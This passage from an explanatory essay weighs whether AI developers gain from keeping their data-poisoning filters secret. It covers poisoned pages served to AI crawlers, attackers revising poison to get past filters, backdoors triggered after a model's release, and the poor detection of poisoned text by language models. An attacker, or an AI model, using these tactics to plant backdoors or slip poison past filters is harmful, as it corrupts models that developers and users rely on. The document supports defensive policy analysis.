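A developer needs secrecy less if it can adapt after the attacker has chosen the poisoned text. Anthropic used this argument to explain why it published the 250-document result even though doing so might encourage attackers. It called poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because attackers choose their poisoned documents before the developer inspects the dataset and the trained model. If the motoring site's owner serves GPTBot a poisoned page in March, the developer can invent a new test in May and run it on the stored copy.

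*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021) makes a similar case about photographs. Some people slightly alter pictures of themselves before posting them, so that a facial recognition system trained on the pictures won't recognise them. The alterations are fixed once a company has scraped the pictures, so the company can adapt its training to them or wait for a better recognition model and apply it to the old pictures. The paper contrasts this with evasion attacks, in which the defender commits to a finished system first and the attacker then alters an input to fool it.

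Artists have had a similar problem with tools that alter images to disrupt AI training. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that the protection weakens when the people training a model adapt to it, or even just enlarge the images.

The argument is weaker for text. A company training a facial recognition system has a name attached to each picture, so it can measure whether a new method recognises the person. But nobody can supply the correct answer to whether Citroën is more comfortable than Renault, so a developer that reads the motoring page a year later, with better software, still has to decide whether its author was sincere.

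Even plain errors are difficult to detect automatically. Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the same instructions as the human annotators who had looked for defects in Poison Fountain's output. On a scale where 0 means agreement by chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the models scored between 0.16 and 0.57 against the human verdicts, while the annotators scored 0.92 against one another. A classifier that rates the educational value of web pages scored Poison Fountain's text slightly above ordinary FineWeb text, at 1.21 against 1.14. A developer that relied on these tools would act after the attacker but would have no good way to filter out the poisoned text.

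It also matters when a developer discovers the poisoning. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning research, divides defences into those that clean the data and those that modify the model or its training. A developer that finds the motoring page before training can delete it, but one that finds it afterwards has to repair the model or retrain it, and retraining a large model is extremely expensive. According to the survey, a defender's options also depend on whether it has a separate set of clean data for comparison. A company controls its own training and its model's parameters, but it can't easily be sure that any large collection of web text is clean.

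An attacker can also change the poisoned text to get past a filter. Poison Fountain's developer announced 11 versions in about four months, so a filter built to recognise one version could be out of date within weeks. Stored copies of old versions don't change, and an AI company can remove them before its next training run, but each new crawl may bring in text from a version it hasn't seen. An attacker who plants a backdoor also chooses when to trigger it, which could be months after the company has checked and released the model.

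Still, an attacker has to write a page before the developer filters it, so the developer can use checks that couldn't have leaked because they didn't exist yet. A developer that has changed its filters since last year has little reason to keep the old ones secret. A company that runs the same filters for five years loses most of this advantage, even if it keeps them secret.

### Developers that publish their pipelines

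Graf and colleagues think that developers who publish their data and tools may be easier to attack than those who keep them secret. The teams behind Olmo, DCLM and FineWeb disclose their exact data sources and share their filtering software, so an attacker could refine poison against the real filters. But Graf and colleagues state that nobody has yet analysed how far an attacker could exploit this information. In their own trial, showing GPT-4.1 the filters' results didn't significantly help its comments get through. Someone who controls whole pages might gain more from seeing those results.

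A company could measure how much secrecy helps without publishing anything. It could ask two teams to write the same number of poisoned pages, give one team its filters and the other only public information, and compare how many pages survived filtering. If the informed team did no better, the company would have little security reason to hide its filters. If 20 times as many of the informed team's pages survived, the company would know roughly how much protection secrecy provided and how much a leak would weaken its defence.

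Graf and colleagues also worry about developers who train models in languages with little text online, because an attacker could more easily produce a large share of that text. If a crawl held 100,000 pages in such a language, a thousand poisoned pages would be 1 per cent of them, compared with about 0.0001 per cent of the billion or so English pages in a monthly Common Crawl. Secrecy does little to protect these developers, since anyone can use Common Crawl's index to see how scarce a language is. The danger may be smaller for backdoors, which seem to depend on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share.

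Publishing a corpus also helps people find poison in it. Zhang and colleagues were able to find the Nepenthes page in FineWeb because anyone can download and search the corpus. Its maintainers can now remove the page, and developers who use FineWeb can check their own copies.

### What secrecy costs outsiders

Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl for poison because AI companies do not publish what their own crawlers fetch or store. They could not count captures in GPTBot's or ClaudeBot's collections, or test a company's own filters. Researchers therefore cannot tell whether a company's filters are much better or much worse than FineWeb's.

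Secrecy also disadvantages publishers. A newspaper that refuses GPTBot can see in its log that the crawler has stayed away, but it can't check whether OpenAI also removed the newspaper's articles from the public datasets it uses. The EU's AI Office could demand the documents from OpenAI, but the newspaper might never see them.

Secrecy can also leave other developers without a warning. If OpenAI discovered that the motoring site was sending GPTBot a special page, Anthropic would want to know, because the site might be doing the same to ClaudeBot. OpenAI could share the site's address without disclosing its filters, but it might hesitate if the warning revealed how it had caught the site, since the site's owner could then learn to recognise the next check.

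Companies could reduce these drawbacks without helping attackers much. Once training is finished, a developer could publish the list of sites it crawled, since attackers could no longer alter the copies used for training. The list would still help attackers choose sites to target next time, so the developer might instead share it only with auditors who agree to keep it confidential.

Auditors could also run samples of known poison, such as Poison Fountain's text, through a company's filters and publish only the share that survived. An attacker could use that figure to estimate how many pages to publish, but not to work out how to write pages that pass the filters.
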